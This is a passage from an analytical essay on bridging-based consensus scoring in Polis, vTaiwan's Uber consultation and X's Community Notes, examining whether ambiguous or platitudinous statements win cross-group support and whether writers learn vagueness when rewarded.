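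Passes also affect how often Polis shows a statement. Small and colleagues give the formula for a statement's priority, which determines its chance of being the next one that a voter sees:

priority = [ p(agree) × (1 − p(pass)) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5)) ]²

Here p(agree) and p(pass) are the estimated rates of agreement and passing among all participants, and N is the number of votes so far. E measures how far a vote on the statement moves a person from the centre of the opinion map, so it is higher for statements that separate the groups. The last factor gives new statements more weight, starting at 9, falling to 3 after ten votes, and then approaching 1.

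Suppose a truism and a contested rule have 20 votes each, 14 of them agreements. The other six voters passed on the truism but disagreed with the contested rule. If E is the same for both, the contested rule has almost twice the priority. If E is 1 for the contested rule and 0 for the truism, the contested rule has almost eight times the priority. But if all 20 voters agree with the truism and E is the same for both, the truism has almost twice the priority. The formula gives truisms lower priority only if voters pass on them or other statements separate the groups much better.

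The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* interprets frequent passes as a sign of unclear phrasing, irrelevance or lack of focus. It adds that there is active discussion about whether people also pass on experts' statements because the language is technical. If they do, the formula could give low priority to some of the most precise statements as well as the empty ones. A few early passes can have a lasting effect. After three passes, a statement has 1/256 of the priority of one with three agreements, if E is the same for both. Polis may still show it to someone, because any statement the moderators have accepted can appear at any time, according to the project's *Semi Randomly*.

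A low priority also has little effect on the final score, which depends mainly on the share of voters who agree and only slightly on the number of voters. A rarely shown truism with ten votes in each of two groups, all of them agreements, has a group-aware consensus of about 0.84. With 100 such votes in each group, it would have 0.98. Both scores are far above the contested rule's 0.54.

### Giving platitudes less weight

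Blair and colleagues suggest that human moderators or a language model could rate how substantial each statement is. The score averages over the divisions that statements create, and platitudes and off-topic statements would count for less in that average.

Suppose that 196 of 200 people approve a platitude and four do not. Under the version of the p-mean that takes the lower of two rates, those four people make up a whole side, so each of them can change another statement's result on that division by 25 percentage points. Reducing the platitude's weight would limit their influence and help to focus the score on the divisions that matter. It would make little difference to pairwise disagreement, because a 98-to-2 percent division can contribute at most 0.08 to the average, compared with 1 for an even division.

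The proposal would not usefully lower the platitude's own score. The weight applies to a statement when it divides people into groups for scoring other statements. The platitude's own score is an average over the divisions that all the statements on the list create. If everyone approves the platitude, no other statement can do better on any of them, so it stays at the top however an organizer weights the divisions.

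A nearly unanimous platitude might even gain slightly. A statement scores zero on the division it creates, whether the score uses pairwise disagreement or the lower of the two rates, because nobody on one side of that division approved it. Ignoring the platitude's own division therefore removes a zero from its average. On a list of 54 statements, as in Seattle, this would raise its score by a factor of 54/53, or about 2 percent.

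To push platitudes down the ranking, an organizer would have to multiply each statement's own score by its rating. For example, a platitude with a bridging score of 0.98 and a rating of 0.3 would drop to 0.29, below a contested rule with a score of 0.54 and a rating of 0.9, which would get 0.49. The result would then depend heavily on whoever assigned the ratings. Blair and colleagues deliberately made their scores independent of what statements mean so that a platform can calculate them from votes alone, which would no longer be possible with a rating of this kind.

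## Measuring ambiguity, and whether ambiguous statements win more support

To rate how much a statement says without relying on one person's impression of the wording, organizers could show several people the same concrete cases, ask what the statement permits in each, and see how often the answers differ. Dong and colleagues used this idea to create a measure of ambiguity called the DELTA score (Divergence Evaluation of Linguistic Text Ambiguity), which they used to test whether ambiguous statements win more support from opposing groups.

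### How the DELTA score works

The calculation needs a list of rules on one topic, a set of cases and a varied group of raters. It has five steps:

1. For every rule and case, each rater answers two questions: does the rule permit this, and does the rule prohibit it? A yes counts as 1 and a no as 0.
2. The rater's judgment is x = (permit + 1 − prohibit) / 2. It is 1 if the rater thinks the rule permits the case and does not prohibit it, 0 if the rater thinks the opposite, and 0.5 if the rater gives the same answer to both questions.
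3. The average of x over all raters is the pooled judgment, X.
4. The disagreement on the case is 4 × X × (1 − X).
5. The DELTA score of the rule is the average disagreement over all cases.

The second question is for cases that a rule does not address. Dong and colleagues give the example of a student who uses AI to quiz herself on the course material, in a classroom with a rule that students cannot use AI for their homework. The rule clearly doesn't prohibit this, but a rater may hesitate to say that the rule permits it.

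The formula in step 4 comes from the probability that two raters picked at random will give opposite verdicts. If X is the chance that a rater gives a favourable verdict, this probability is 2 × X × (1 − X). It is never more than one half, so doubling it gives a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose raters apply the rule "The AI should be fair when it discusses abortion" to four responses, with these invented results:

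| The AI's response | Pooled judgment | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Presents both sides, then gives its own verdict | 0.5 | 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 |
| Presents both sides and gives no verdict | 0.75 | 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75 |
| Corrects a medical error in the user's question | 1 | 0 |
| Mocks the user for asking | 0 | 0 |

The DELTA score is (1 + 0.75 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.4375.

A pooled judgment of 0.5 can arise in different ways. Half the raters may be sure that the rule permits the verdict while the other half are sure that it prohibits it, or every rater may be unable to decide. Both situations produce a disagreement of 1, but the formula can be split to tell them apart:

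disagreement = average of 4 × x × (1 − x) over the raters + 4 × variance of x across the raters

The first term measures how undecided individual raters are, and the second measures how much raters differ from each other. The terms are 0 and 1 when raters split into two confident camps, and 1 and 0 when nobody can decide. In the example with a pooled judgment of 0.75, half the raters might be sure that the rule permits the response and the other half undecided, which gives terms of 0.5 and 0.25. The distinction is useful for repairing a rule, because Chen and Zhang (2023), cited by Dong and colleagues, found that extra context helps with a reader's own uncertainty, while discussion helps with disagreement between readers.

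A score of 0.4375 means little by itself, because easier cases would lower it and a more divided group of raters would raise it. DELTA scores can rank rules only if the same kinds of raters have applied them to the same cases.

### Simulated raters and real ones

Dong and colleagues used language models in place of people because the method needs so many answers. One of the Polis conversations they studied had 515 statements to score. With 40 cases, 30 raters and two questions each, that comes to more than 1.2 million answers.

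To produce cases, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5 two statements from the conversation and asked for three short scenarios that complied with the first and violated the second. They did this for 30 pairs and kept 40 or 60 of the 90 scenarios. GPT-5 also invented 30 raters, in pairs with opposing interests, and described each in five sentences. A cheaper Google model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, then answered the questions as each rater. The researchers turned off its step-by-step reasoning, partly because reasoning tends to make the simulated raters agree. Some raters fit the topic poorly. For a British question about reducing the prison population, one was a homeowner in Oakland County, Michigan, who wanted to see the savings on her property tax bill.

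Dong and colleagues checked the simulation against people, using their 20 university speech policies and 20 campus controversies. Each American participant applied two policies to all 20 cases and was told to set aside their own opinion of the speech. Each policy had 30 raters, split evenly among Democrats, Republicans and independents. The rank correlation between the human and simulated scores was 0.48, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Dong and colleagues call this correlation moderate, and they measured it on one topic.

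The alternatives did worse. A score based on how concrete a policy's words are, taken from a dictionary of about 40,000 ratings, had little relation to the human results. Language models that rated each policy's ambiguity directly, from 1 to 7, did slightly better but still poorly. They still did poorly when asked to imagine scenarios and predict disagreement.

Direct ratings did even worse on a set of 20 policies about Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic. Following the distinction between surface and operational ambiguity, the researchers designed ten policies to sound vague but be easy to apply, and ten to sound concrete but divide readers. The simulated DELTA scores ranked the ten easy-to-apply policies as the least ambiguous, while the direct ratings put the policies in nearly the reverse order. This is a reason not to delete statements just because a chatbot rates them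 as vague. It's weaker evidence that DELTA works on real disputes, since the researchers built the test to expose the weakness of direct ratings and described the simulated raters as people who would interpret the key terms differently.

### Ambiguity and support in four Polis conversations

If ambiguity helps people agree, statements with higher DELTA scores should also have higher bridging scores. Dong and colleagues looked for this pattern in the 2015 Taiwanese conversation about Uber and in three 2022 conversations that accompanied Austria's national citizens' assembly on climate policy. Their bridging score was max-min agreement, the lower of the two opinion groups' approval rates.

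They tested only statements that at least 20 percent of each group had responded to, then repeated the analysis with other cutoffs from 0 to 90 percent.

| Conversation | Statements scored | Statements tested at the 20 percent cutoff | Rank correlation between ambiguity and bridging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | 72 | 63 | Never clearly different from zero |
| Production and consumption | 275 | 126 | Never clearly different from zero |
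| Housing | 314 | 91 | About −0.15 with no cutoff, and no stable pattern above that |
| Energy | 515 | 133 | Negative at every cutoff, and clearly so (−0.14 to −0.30) from 10 to 40 percent |

None of the conversations showed the stable positive correlation that the idea predicts. Dong and colleagues consider the negative correlation in the energy conversation only suggestive, because it appears in just one of the four conversations and is weaker with raw scores than with rankings. They tentatively suggest that opposing groups may find it easier to unite behind a concrete solution, because an ambiguous proposal may not reassure either side about what it would mean in practice.

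Their calculation of approval leaves out passes, whereas Polis counts a pass against a statement. Leaving out passes favours ambiguous statements if voters pass on them more often than on clear ones. Even with this possible advantage, ambiguous statements did not get higher approval than clear ones.

However, the modest match between simulated and human raters makes the test less sensitive. Suppose human-rated ambiguity has a correlation of 0.3 with bridging. Simulated scores that correlate with human scores at 0.48 would then show a correlation with bridging of only about 0.14, if their errors are unrelated to approval. With 133 statements, a correlation must reach about 0.17 before researchers can confidently distinguish it from zero, and with 63 statements it must reach about 0.25. The test could therefore miss a moderate advantage for ambiguous statements in any one conversation, though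 it would be surprising if it missed a large one in all four. The match could also be worse than 0.48 here, since nobody compared the simulated raters with people on these topics. The simulated raters judged English machine translations of statements that people had written in Chinese and German.

The data are also observational. Ambiguous and clear statements can differ in length, tone and extremity, and any of these could affect the votes. If angry slogans were both ambiguous and unpopular, for instance, they could hide a benefit that ambiguity brings to milder statements. Comparing different proposals can't show whether making a particular proposal more ambiguous would win it more votes, which is what a writer who wants a higher score needs to know. Probably few of the people who wrote statements in Taiwan and Austria were trying to raise a bridging score. A writer who was trying to might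 use ambiguity more skilfully than someone who was merely unclear.

### Machine-written statements of common ground

Dong and colleagues also examined statements from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that Tessler and colleagues (2024) built to help small groups find common ground. In Tessler and colleagues' experiment with a representative sample of British residents, groups of four or five people wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to raise the minimum wage. The system wrote four candidate statements for each group, and the members rated and ranked them. The members then criticized the winning statement, and the system wrote four revised statements for another round of rating.

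Dong and colleagues calculated DELTA scores for 612 winning statements on eight questions, again with simulated raters. To test whether ambiguity helps unite people who disagree, they kept only the 203 deliberations in which at least one member had initially supported the proposal and at least one had opposed it. These contained 1,706 agreement ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

As ambiguity rose, the share of people who strongly agreed fell considerably. The shares who slightly agreed or were neutral together rose by about the same amount, and the share who disagreed changed little. Ambiguity therefore seems to have reduced enthusiasm somewhat without winning over opponents.

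A bridging score would miss part of this loss. Polis records slight and strong agreement as the same vote, so an ambiguous statement scores lower only when its lukewarm supporters pass or disagree. The comparison also includes only winning statements, so it would not show whether ambiguity had helped a statement beat its rivals within a group.

Several of the same researchers had earlier built a system to find statements a group would agree with, described in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022). A language model wrote 16 candidate statements for a group. A second model predicted from each member's written opinion how much that person would agree with each candidate, and the system chose the one with the highest predicted average. Participants preferred the system's statements to the best opinions written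 by members of their own groups more than 65 percent of the time.

One example that Bakker and colleagues picked at random from those on divisive questions was about lowering speed limits. One participant wanted lower limits because of pollution and road deaths, another wanted them only in some places, such as built-up areas, and a third thought the existing limits were mostly fine. The system's statement said that current limits were appropriate and asked for stricter enforcement near schools and more education about the effects of driving too fast. It left out the demand for lower limits. The statement isn't especially ambiguous, since most readers would agree that a lower national limit doesn't fit it. It is closer to being bland, because it replaces part of the dispute with measures that none of the three had opposed.

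### Empty statements can score 0 or 1

DELTA cannot reliably detect statements of that kind, because it measures only whether raters agree about what a statement rules out. If every rater thinks that a rule permits every case, the pooled judgment is always 1, the disagreement is always 4 × 1 × 0 = 0, and the DELTA score is 0. A precise rule that permits some cases and forbids others also scores 0 if everyone applies it alike.

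An empty statement can also receive the highest possible score. For example, raters might apply the policy "The university affirms its commitment to truth" to a student's joke about the weather. If they all reason that the policy permits the joke because it doesn't forbid it, they all give a judgment of 1, and the disagreement is 0. If they all reason that the policy has nothing to do with the joke, they answer no to both questions and give a judgment of 0.5, and the disagreement is 1. The raters understand the policy the same way in both cases and differ only in whether they count what it doesn't forbid as permitted.

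The wording of the questions probably pushes many empty statements towards 0. In the study with people, participants had to assume that the policy was the only one in effect, which encourages them to treat whatever it does not forbid as permitted. For the Polis statements, the simulated raters judged whether a proposal supported or was compatible with the statement, and then whether the proposal contradicted it. Almost any energy policy is compatible with "We should use energy responsibly," and hardly any contradicts it.

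If platitudes did score near 0 for ambiguity, the Polis results are weak evidence about whether blandness wins support, and they might even understate the advantage of ambiguity. Even if the more ambiguous proposals were more popular among those with real substance, a few platitudes with almost no ambiguity and 90 percent approval could cancel that pattern or turn it negative, as in the energy conversation. But if the simulated raters treated silence as indecision, platitudes would have scored near 1, and the lack of a positive correlation would be evidence against the idea that they are popular. Someone could find out which happened by looking up the scores of individual platitudes, and could also use the raters' answers to count how many cases each statement forbids.

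### Experiments with vague candidates

A better test of vague wording would show the same voter a precise and a vague version of one proposal. Political scientists have done this with candidates for office. Tomz and Van Houweling's much-cited *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity* (2009) surveyed 1,001 American adults about whether the government should provide more or fewer services. Each person first chose a position on a seven-point scale, from a large increase to a large decrease, and then chose between two candidates. One candidate took a precise position on the scale, and the other took a vague one, such as promising to increase services without saying how much, which covered three positions.

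Later in the survey, many participants saw the same contest again, with the vague candidate replaced by a precise one at the middle of the range. The vague promise had gained a vote if a participant rejected the candidate who promised a medium increase but accepted the one who promised an unspecified increase. Half the participants saw candidates labelled only with letters, and the other half saw a Democrat and a Republican.

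| Who was choosing | Comparisons | Net gain from vagueness, in percentage points | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, no party labels | 482 | 0.8 | −2 to 4 |
| Everyone, with party labels | 429 | 2.1 | 0 to 4 |
| Voters whose own party's candidate was vague | 114 | 5.3 | 2 to 9 |
| Voters whose opposing party's candidate was vague | 136 | 0.0 | −4 to 4 |
| Independents, with party labels | 179 | 1.7 | −1 to 4 |

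Without party labels, vagueness had no clear effect. The clearest gain was among voters of the candidate's own party, though the numbers are small. Of the 114, the candidate gained seven by being vague and lost one.

Tomz and Van Houweling found a likely reason when they asked participants to guess where a vague candidate really stood. Participants placed candidates from their own party about a third of a scale point closer to their own position than the middle of the candidate's range was. They placed candidates from the other party slightly further away, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Without party labels, they showed no clear bias. Participants therefore assumed the meaning they liked only when the candidate came from their own party. If voters on Polis or Remesh don't know who wrote a statement, they have less reason to assume it means what they would like.

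Voters also differed in how much they liked vagueness. When the candidates had no party labels, people who said they avoided risks were about 9 percentage points less likely to choose the vague one. People who were extremely certain of their own position were also about 9 points less likely to choose that candidate, but this difference could be due to chance. FORRT's *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a later study by Druckman and colleagues (2019) that tried to repeat the result about risk and found no sign that risk-averse people avoided ambiguous candidates. That replication does not affect the finding that vagueness loses candidates few votes overall.

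The vague candidates still gave voters a good deal of information, since a promise to increase services by an unspecified amount rules out four of the seven positions, including every cut. Tomz and Van Houweling chose this level of vagueness because politicians often speak that way. In the 2007–2008 American presidential and vice-presidential debates, 41 percent of the statements about tax levels covered three points of a similar scale, and only about 1 percent covered all seven. They warn that voters might tolerate this kind of vagueness but still reject a candidate who is completely vague. The principle "The AI should be good" is closer to complete vagueness than a promise of an unspecified increase is.

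### When voters punish vagueness

Tiemann (2025), in *Vote choice under certainty, risk, and uncertainty*, asked 1,593 German voters to choose between two unnamed parties placed on an eleven-point left-right scale. When a diagram showed one party at a single point and the other spread over three points, 49.5 percent chose the party with the range. The split was just as even when both parties were centred on the same position.

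The same people also chose between parties described in words, and each quarter of the sample read a different pair of descriptions. One pair included a precise party and a party whose leaders had avoided taking positions on the main issues and would not say what they intended to do in office. Only 25.1 percent of the 395 people who read this pair chose the evasive party. A party divided between rival camps did nearly as badly, with 70.8 percent choosing its precise opponent.

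Tiemann concludes that voters are indifferent to a known range of positions but dislike not knowing the range. One of his results supports the first claim less clearly. When he described a three-point range in words, 59.8 percent chose the precise party. He sees no penalty in this, because 60.5 percent of a separate group had preferred a left-liberal party to a centre-right one when both were precise. But he also reports assigning the precise position at random to the left-liberal or the centre-right party. If so, the left's popularity should roughly cancel out, and the unclear party would have lost about ten points because of its range. The evasive party still did much worse than the party with a known range.

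Voters may have rejected the evasive party because they could not tell where it stood, or because they disliked leaders who dodge questions. Tiemann favours the second explanation, since distance on the political scale affected people's choices about as strongly as before, but his experiment can't separate the two. The difference matters for statements about AI because his participants read an explicit account of the leaders' evasion. A voter who sees "The AI should be fair when it discusses abortion" has to notice the vagueness without being told.

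The effect of ambiguity also depends on its type and on what competitors offer. In experiments for *Varieties of Ambiguity*, Nasr (2023) asked about 22,000 people in 14 European countries to compare a precise party with an ambiguous one on European integration. Vague statements and statements that took both sides did better than reversals of position or attacks on rivals that didn't reveal the party's own position. Ambiguity helped a party when no competitor offered what the voter wanted, and hurt it when a competitor explicitly agreed with the voter.

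Simas found less benefit in a study of a real candidate, *Medicare for All, Some, or None*, which used the unclear position on healthcare that Kamala Harris took while seeking the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination. Ambiguity gave her little or no advantage over two leading rivals, and among some participants it hurt her against one of them, Elizabeth Warren. It also made participants view her less favourably relative to Donald Trump. These studies may conflict partly because they define ambiguity differently. In *Is there clarity in ambiguity*, a review of research on political parties, Lefevere (2023) complains that studies use different concepts of ambiguity, which makes their theories hard to combine.

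The candidate experiments also differ from public votes on AI principles in how people vote, which may make vagueness safer for a writer. Participants had to choose between two candidates, so a vague candidate lost whenever voters preferred a precise rival. On Polis, people vote on each statement separately and can approve as many as they like, so voters who prefer a precise rule can still approve a vague one.

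## What writers learn when they are rewarded for broad support

The candidate experiments tested how voters react to wording that researchers had chosen. On Polis, participants choose the wording themselves. A writer whose precise proposal fails can make it vaguer until the objectors stop objecting, or find out what they dislike and change that part. Either approach may raise the score, but a vaguer rule gives less guidance.

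### Students competing for predicted support

In *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which 44 US university students tried to write popular policies. Agora is a web tool for practising how to find consensus. The students wrote one policy on the minimum wage and one on whether companies should hire domestic applicants ahead of foreign ones.

The simulated voters were based on real people. An AI interviewer had spoken with 90 Americans of mixed politics about their working lives and their views on both issues. Whenever a student entered a policy, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 read each transcript and predicted that person's support for it, from 0 to 100. The student could then revise the policy and run the prediction again. Agora had a leaderboard. Students received $10 for taking part, and those whose policies won the most support received a $50 bonus.

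The researchers randomly assigned the students to two groups. Both groups saw the 90 people spread along a line according to their predicted support. Students in the full version could also click on a person and hear a 60-to-90-second interview clip chosen to explain that person's position. The control group saw only how the distribution moved.

Both arms raised average predicted support from about 50 percent to between 70 and 75 percent. To judge the statements themselves, Ravi and colleagues had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, score every version a student had entered, and then averaged over the versions. Nonsense entries scored zero, and for all others the formula was:

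quality = (specificity/3 + justification/2 + acknowledgement of other perspectives) / 3

"Hiring should be fair to everyone" scores 0 for specificity, and "Minimum wage should be raised" scores 1. Naming a figure such as $15 raises the score to 2, and also specifying who pays for the increase can raise it to 3.

| Measure | Scale | Reasons available | Distribution only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
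| Overall quality | 0–1 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.053 |
| Acknowledgement of other perspectives | 0–1 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.003 |
| Specificity | 0–3 | 1.68 | 1.57 | 0.635 |
| Justification | 0–2 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.618 |

About four-fifths of the gap in overall quality comes from acknowledgement, the only part that differed significantly between the arms. A statement can earn the acknowledgement point without ruling out much. One of the rubric's examples describes a policy of giving domestic workers "a fair first shot", hiring on best qualifications, and bringing in foreign talent where skills are scarce. An employer could defend almost any hiring decision under that policy, so the example is close to a bundled statement. The rubric treats it the same as another example that adds a definite demand, that the government pay small businesses a stipend.

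The specificity scores matter more here. Both averages lie between "a direction" and "a figure or condition", so students with money at stake mostly did not write platitudes. But the students who could hear people's reasons had no clear advantage in specificity, and their better-rated statements were no more popular. The leaderboard therefore gave students little reason to improve a statement in ways that didn't win support.

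Ravi and colleagues also interviewed 12 of the students. One who saw only the distribution described "trying to convolute the statement" instead of considering more points of view. Another remark from that arm, probably by the same student, was about adding "more and more words that kind of mask the meaning". A student in the full version learned nearly the opposite about length, saying "the less you say, it seems better". These students had found they could make a statement more popular by making it harder to understand or leaving things out. But Ravi and colleagues quote only three students from the control arm, so we can't tell from the interviews how common the tactic was. A policy obscured by added conditions could also score well on the rubric, which gives high marks for including several conditions in one statement.

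Other students used what they heard to change the policy. One responded to worries about skilled workers with a tiered minimum wage that set a higher floor for first responders. Another proposed hiring overseas workers only when they were demonstrably more skilled, and otherwise training domestic ones. Such changes did not always raise the score. When one student added an explicit subsidy for small businesses, the simulated voters "acted like it never existed".

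A drift toward vagueness would appear as a fall in specificity from one revision to the next, but Ravi and colleagues chart only overall quality. A statement could become less specific while its overall quality held steady if it also acknowledged more perspectives. Average quality ranged from roughly 35 to 60 out of 100 with reasons available and from 25 to 50 without them.

Statements were much less specific on the second issue, hiring, than on the first, the minimum wage. Rescaled to 0–100, specificity in the two arms was 68 and 62 for the minimum wage and 44 and 42 for hiring. All the students did the minimum wage first, so they may have learned from it that vague wording is rewarded and applied this to hiring. But a wage policy is naturally stated as a dollar figure, unlike a hiring policy, and students said they knew less about hiring. Ravi and colleagues also mention fatigue as a possible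 explanation.

The experiment had no group of students who wrote without a reward, so it can't show how the reward changed their writing. It also relied on GPT-4.1 to predict how interviewees would vote. Those predictions matched the interviewees' stated positions 82 percent of the time, but only the two original proposals were checked, one of which was a $30 minimum wage. The check doesn't show whether GPT-4.1 can predict how people would react to small changes in wording. A student who learned to convolute a policy may therefore have learned what raises predicted support rather than actual support.

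### Tang's account of the Uber consultation

Audrey Tang, a programmer and activist who later became Taiwan's digital minister, gives a more hopeful account of what people learn. Tang helped run vTaiwan, the public process that used Polis to discuss Uber in 2015. The fullest version is in the transcript of *BBC Click interview part 1* (2019). At first, Tang says, people compete for approval within their own camp. But Polis also had a tab showing opinions that all groups could live with, where the leading statement might start at only 60 percent. People noticed they could compete for that position too, and offered "more eclectic, more nuanced statements" to win support from the other side.

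This account answers several objections to bridging scores. Tang later said that ideas with more than 85 percent approval across groups became the agenda for ministers, so writers had something to gain. Tang points out elsewhere that 2,000 supporters voting identically would still have to convince the other groups, so a camp could not win by numbers alone. The successful proposals were also specific, including fair insurance rules and a duty to serve rural areas.

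The best example is a statement that Tang paraphrases as allowing surge pricing but not fares below the existing taxi meter. Taxi drivers mainly feared being undercut, so a writer who separated price increases from price cuts could address that fear and still let Uber charge more at busy times. The writer removed one objectionable part and kept a usable rule that excludes a definite set of fares. The Agora student who proposed a tiered wage did something similar.

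In the same BBC interview, Tang also says that if people take demands made within one camp and "abstract this out enough", the result will appeal to the other camp too. This fits the worry that rewarding broad support makes statements vague. A writer can abstract "ban Uber" to "every driver should carry insurance", which is still a rule, or further to "safety matters", which is barely one. Tang lists both insurance and the importance of safety among the points of consensus.

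Journalists have repeated the account without adding independent evidence. In the BBC article *Crossing Divides*, Miller quotes Tang on people competing to write nuanced statements. MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* makes the same claim and then quotes Tang. Miller also says that vTaiwan had not yet faced an issue that deeply divided the country.

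### What the record of the consultation shows

There is clear support for the part of Tang's account in which participants could see which opinions were winning. The consultation's instructions, in *UberX 自用車載客*, told them to click on "common opinions" to see what people with different positions agreed on.

In *Sorting a Public*, the researchers Moats and Tseng followed the consultation day by day. Their appendix lists the statements with their authors and times, so readers can check who wrote the successful proposals. Statements about insurance for Uber drivers, local taxes and higher prices at peak times all came from the moderator's account on June 30, two weeks before official voting began. Participants' votes showed wide support for these ideas, but nobody had to learn from the scores to write them.

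Much of the later text also came from the moderator's account. The first 134 statements run to July 29. Of these, 73 passed moderation, and 44 of those 73 came from that account. Some of those 44 were new, and others reworded what participants had written.

Participants also had few chances to learn from their own results. Participants wrote 88 of the statements in that list, but only four of the 59 people who wrote them added another more than half a day after their first. Two of the four kept writing much as before. A third first argued that Uber was an IT company, and later asked the transport ministry to publish its investigation of Uber, a request both camps might accept.

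The fourth is the best example of the learning that Tang describes. On July 25 this participant wrote that Uber offered higher quality and safety than a taxi, and the moderator removed the statement. The next day the same person wrote that the government should improve the quality and management of taxis, which could then match Uber's service. This closely resembles the statement that, according to Miller, won 95 percent support across all groups. The new statement still criticizes taxis, but in a way that a taxi driver could approve. It would score 1 for specificity on the Agora rubric because it gives a direction but no measure, and it leaves open whether Uber may operate.

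People can also learn by watching, and first-time writers may have studied the common opinions before contributing. If many did, later statements should have been less partisan, but the late entries are mixed. On July 27 two participants submitted the sentence "I think Uber provides a convenient and high quality service" four times in about five minutes, and on July 29 another wrote that Uber was simply better than a taxi. Over the same days, others proposed specific rules. One would have let private drivers carry passengers twice a day if they registered and bought insurance, and another would have recorded every trip by GPS.

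Moats and Tseng think that participants shifted midway through the consultation from discussing regulation to praising and criticizing Uber as a company. The software had divided participants into two groups slightly earlier. Moats and Tseng suspect that showing people two camps may have hardened their positions, though they cannot tell whether the grouping caused the change or resulted from it.

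The timing also weakens a popular detail of the story, Miller's claim that four groups became two as people drafted more nuanced statements. In the recalculated data that Moats and Tseng used, there were four groups on July 15, three on July 16 and two on July 17. Tang's 2016 post, excerpted in Nishio's *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan*, also places the merger in the first few days. By July 17 only four statements by participants had survived moderation, and none was a compromise. Polis also recalculates the number of groups as votes come in, so a smaller number does not mean that people have moved closer together.

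The consultation therefore provides good evidence that specific proposals can win support from opposing camps, but only weak evidence that competition taught participants to write them. There is also no sign that participants became vaguer. Moats and Tseng mention indications that advanced users knew how to use the algorithm to their advantage.

### Volunteer writers of Community Notes

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, offers a longer record of people writing for approval across groups. Volunteers propose notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other agree that it is helpful. This rule replaced a simple majority in March 2022. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) reports that the platform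 told contributors about the change through a banner in the product. The study examines how contributors rated notes, so it doesn't show how the new rule affected their writing.

Writers have several reasons to aim for a high score. According to *Community Notes* (2025), volunteers must help five notes reach a verdict by rating them before they may write any, so they see which notes succeed. Writers become Top Writers when they reach a "writing impact" of at least ten and at least 4 percent of their notes are rated helpful. This gives them further abilities, such as seeing users' requests for notes. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) explains that writers can also lose the right to write if raters find too few of their notes helpful.

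Vagueness should be less useful in notes than on Polis, for two reasons. Writers must cite external sources, according to *Request a Note* (2025), and raters judge whether a note is helpful rather than whether they agree with it. Suppose someone posts that crime in a city has doubled. A note that gives the official figure and links to it would help readers decide whether to believe the post. "Crime figures need careful interpretation" would not, though few people would disagree with it. If Polis voters had to judge whether a statement would help settle a case, "The AI should be good" might lose its advantage.

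Even with these incentives, most notes fail. *Bridging Algorithms as Practical Tools for Depolarisation*, an introduction from the Catalan peace institute ICIP, reports that X displays under 10 percent of notes. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) finds that the share of notes rated helpful has broadly declined since May 2024, and warns that repeated failure may drive writers away. If writers were steadily learning how to win, this share should rise, but individual writers could improve even as it falls, because new writers keep joining and the posts change.

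X alerts its experienced Top Writers to a post once enough users have asked for a note. *Request a Note* found that the notes they wrote after at least five requests were more helpful and less polarized than other notes on much-requested posts. Experience may have taught these writers how to appeal to both sides, but X had also selected them for their success, and they could choose which requests to answer.

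None of these findings measures whether notes become vaguer as writers gain experience. Writers could also adapt by changing topic instead of wording. A note about a doctored photograph may win approval more easily than an equally precise note about immigration, so a writer who wants a high success rate could avoid divisive posts. Adapting this way when writing AI principles would produce a list of clear rules on matters nobody disputes.

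### AI writers trained on ratings

An AI system can make far more attempts than a volunteer and learn directly from the results. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that both people and language models write notes, but only people rate them. The ratings would then be used to train the models to write better notes.

X has since put much of this into practice. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) describes a Community Writer that contributors steer through the model's training and inputs, and reports that AI writers supported 86.0 percent growth in helpful notes shown broadly on X. Most of the successful AI notes were on posts where no person had proposed a note. People's notes continued to do well on fast-moving topics and those that need "nuanced awareness". The growth shows that AI writers can produce many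 notes that meet the bridging requirement, but not whether their training made the notes more or less specific.

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) reports a field test in which another AI writer competed with people on X.

| Outcome | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Rated helpful | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Rated not helpful | 1.12% | 4.13% |
| Neither | 85.81% | 77.85% |

The AI's notes won less often than people's and were also rejected less often, with nearly the same average helpfulness. Cautious notes that neither please nor annoy anyone would produce this pattern, but so would a shortage of ratings. The AI had to submit later than people did, and its notes gathered fewer ratings, which X's algorithm penalizes. It still had a higher success rate than 84.7 percent of individual human writers. Its notes were probably not empty, since raters found many of them useful, but a direct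 test would have to compare the claims in AI and human notes on the same posts.

### The conditions for learning

Writers can learn from a bridging score only if they see how statements score, can try again, and gain something by doing better. The four settings meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Setting | Visible results | Repeated attempts | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agora | Predicted support after each revision | Many within one session | A leaderboard and a $50 bonus |
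| Taiwan's Uber consultation | A tab of common opinions | Possible for a month, but rare in the first two weeks of voting | A place on the ministers' agenda |
| Community Notes, volunteers | The verdict on each note | Yes, while they keep the right to write | Publication and Top Writer status |
| Community Notes, AI writers | Ratings used in training | Many | Training favours successful notes |

An ordinary Polis conversation usually resembles the Taiwanese case. Participants may see which statements are popular, but someone who writes one statement and leaves learns nothing from its result. Participants in the Collective Constitutional AI process had little chance to learn, so its broad principles are poor evidence that anyone had learned to be vague from bridging scores.

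Writers can also already know how to win broad support with vague statements. ICIP describes how, in diplomacy, negotiators who cannot agree on how to divide benefits and burdens commonly agree that the division should be "fair". Its example of a successful bridging process is a series of dialogues between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, which produced five demands with over 90 percent support on each side. Some of the "values" and "visions" that scored highest in the same process were fairly vague. Experienced negotiators would not need a leaderboard to learn to write such statements, and they might write them to keep a dialogue going, whatever the score.

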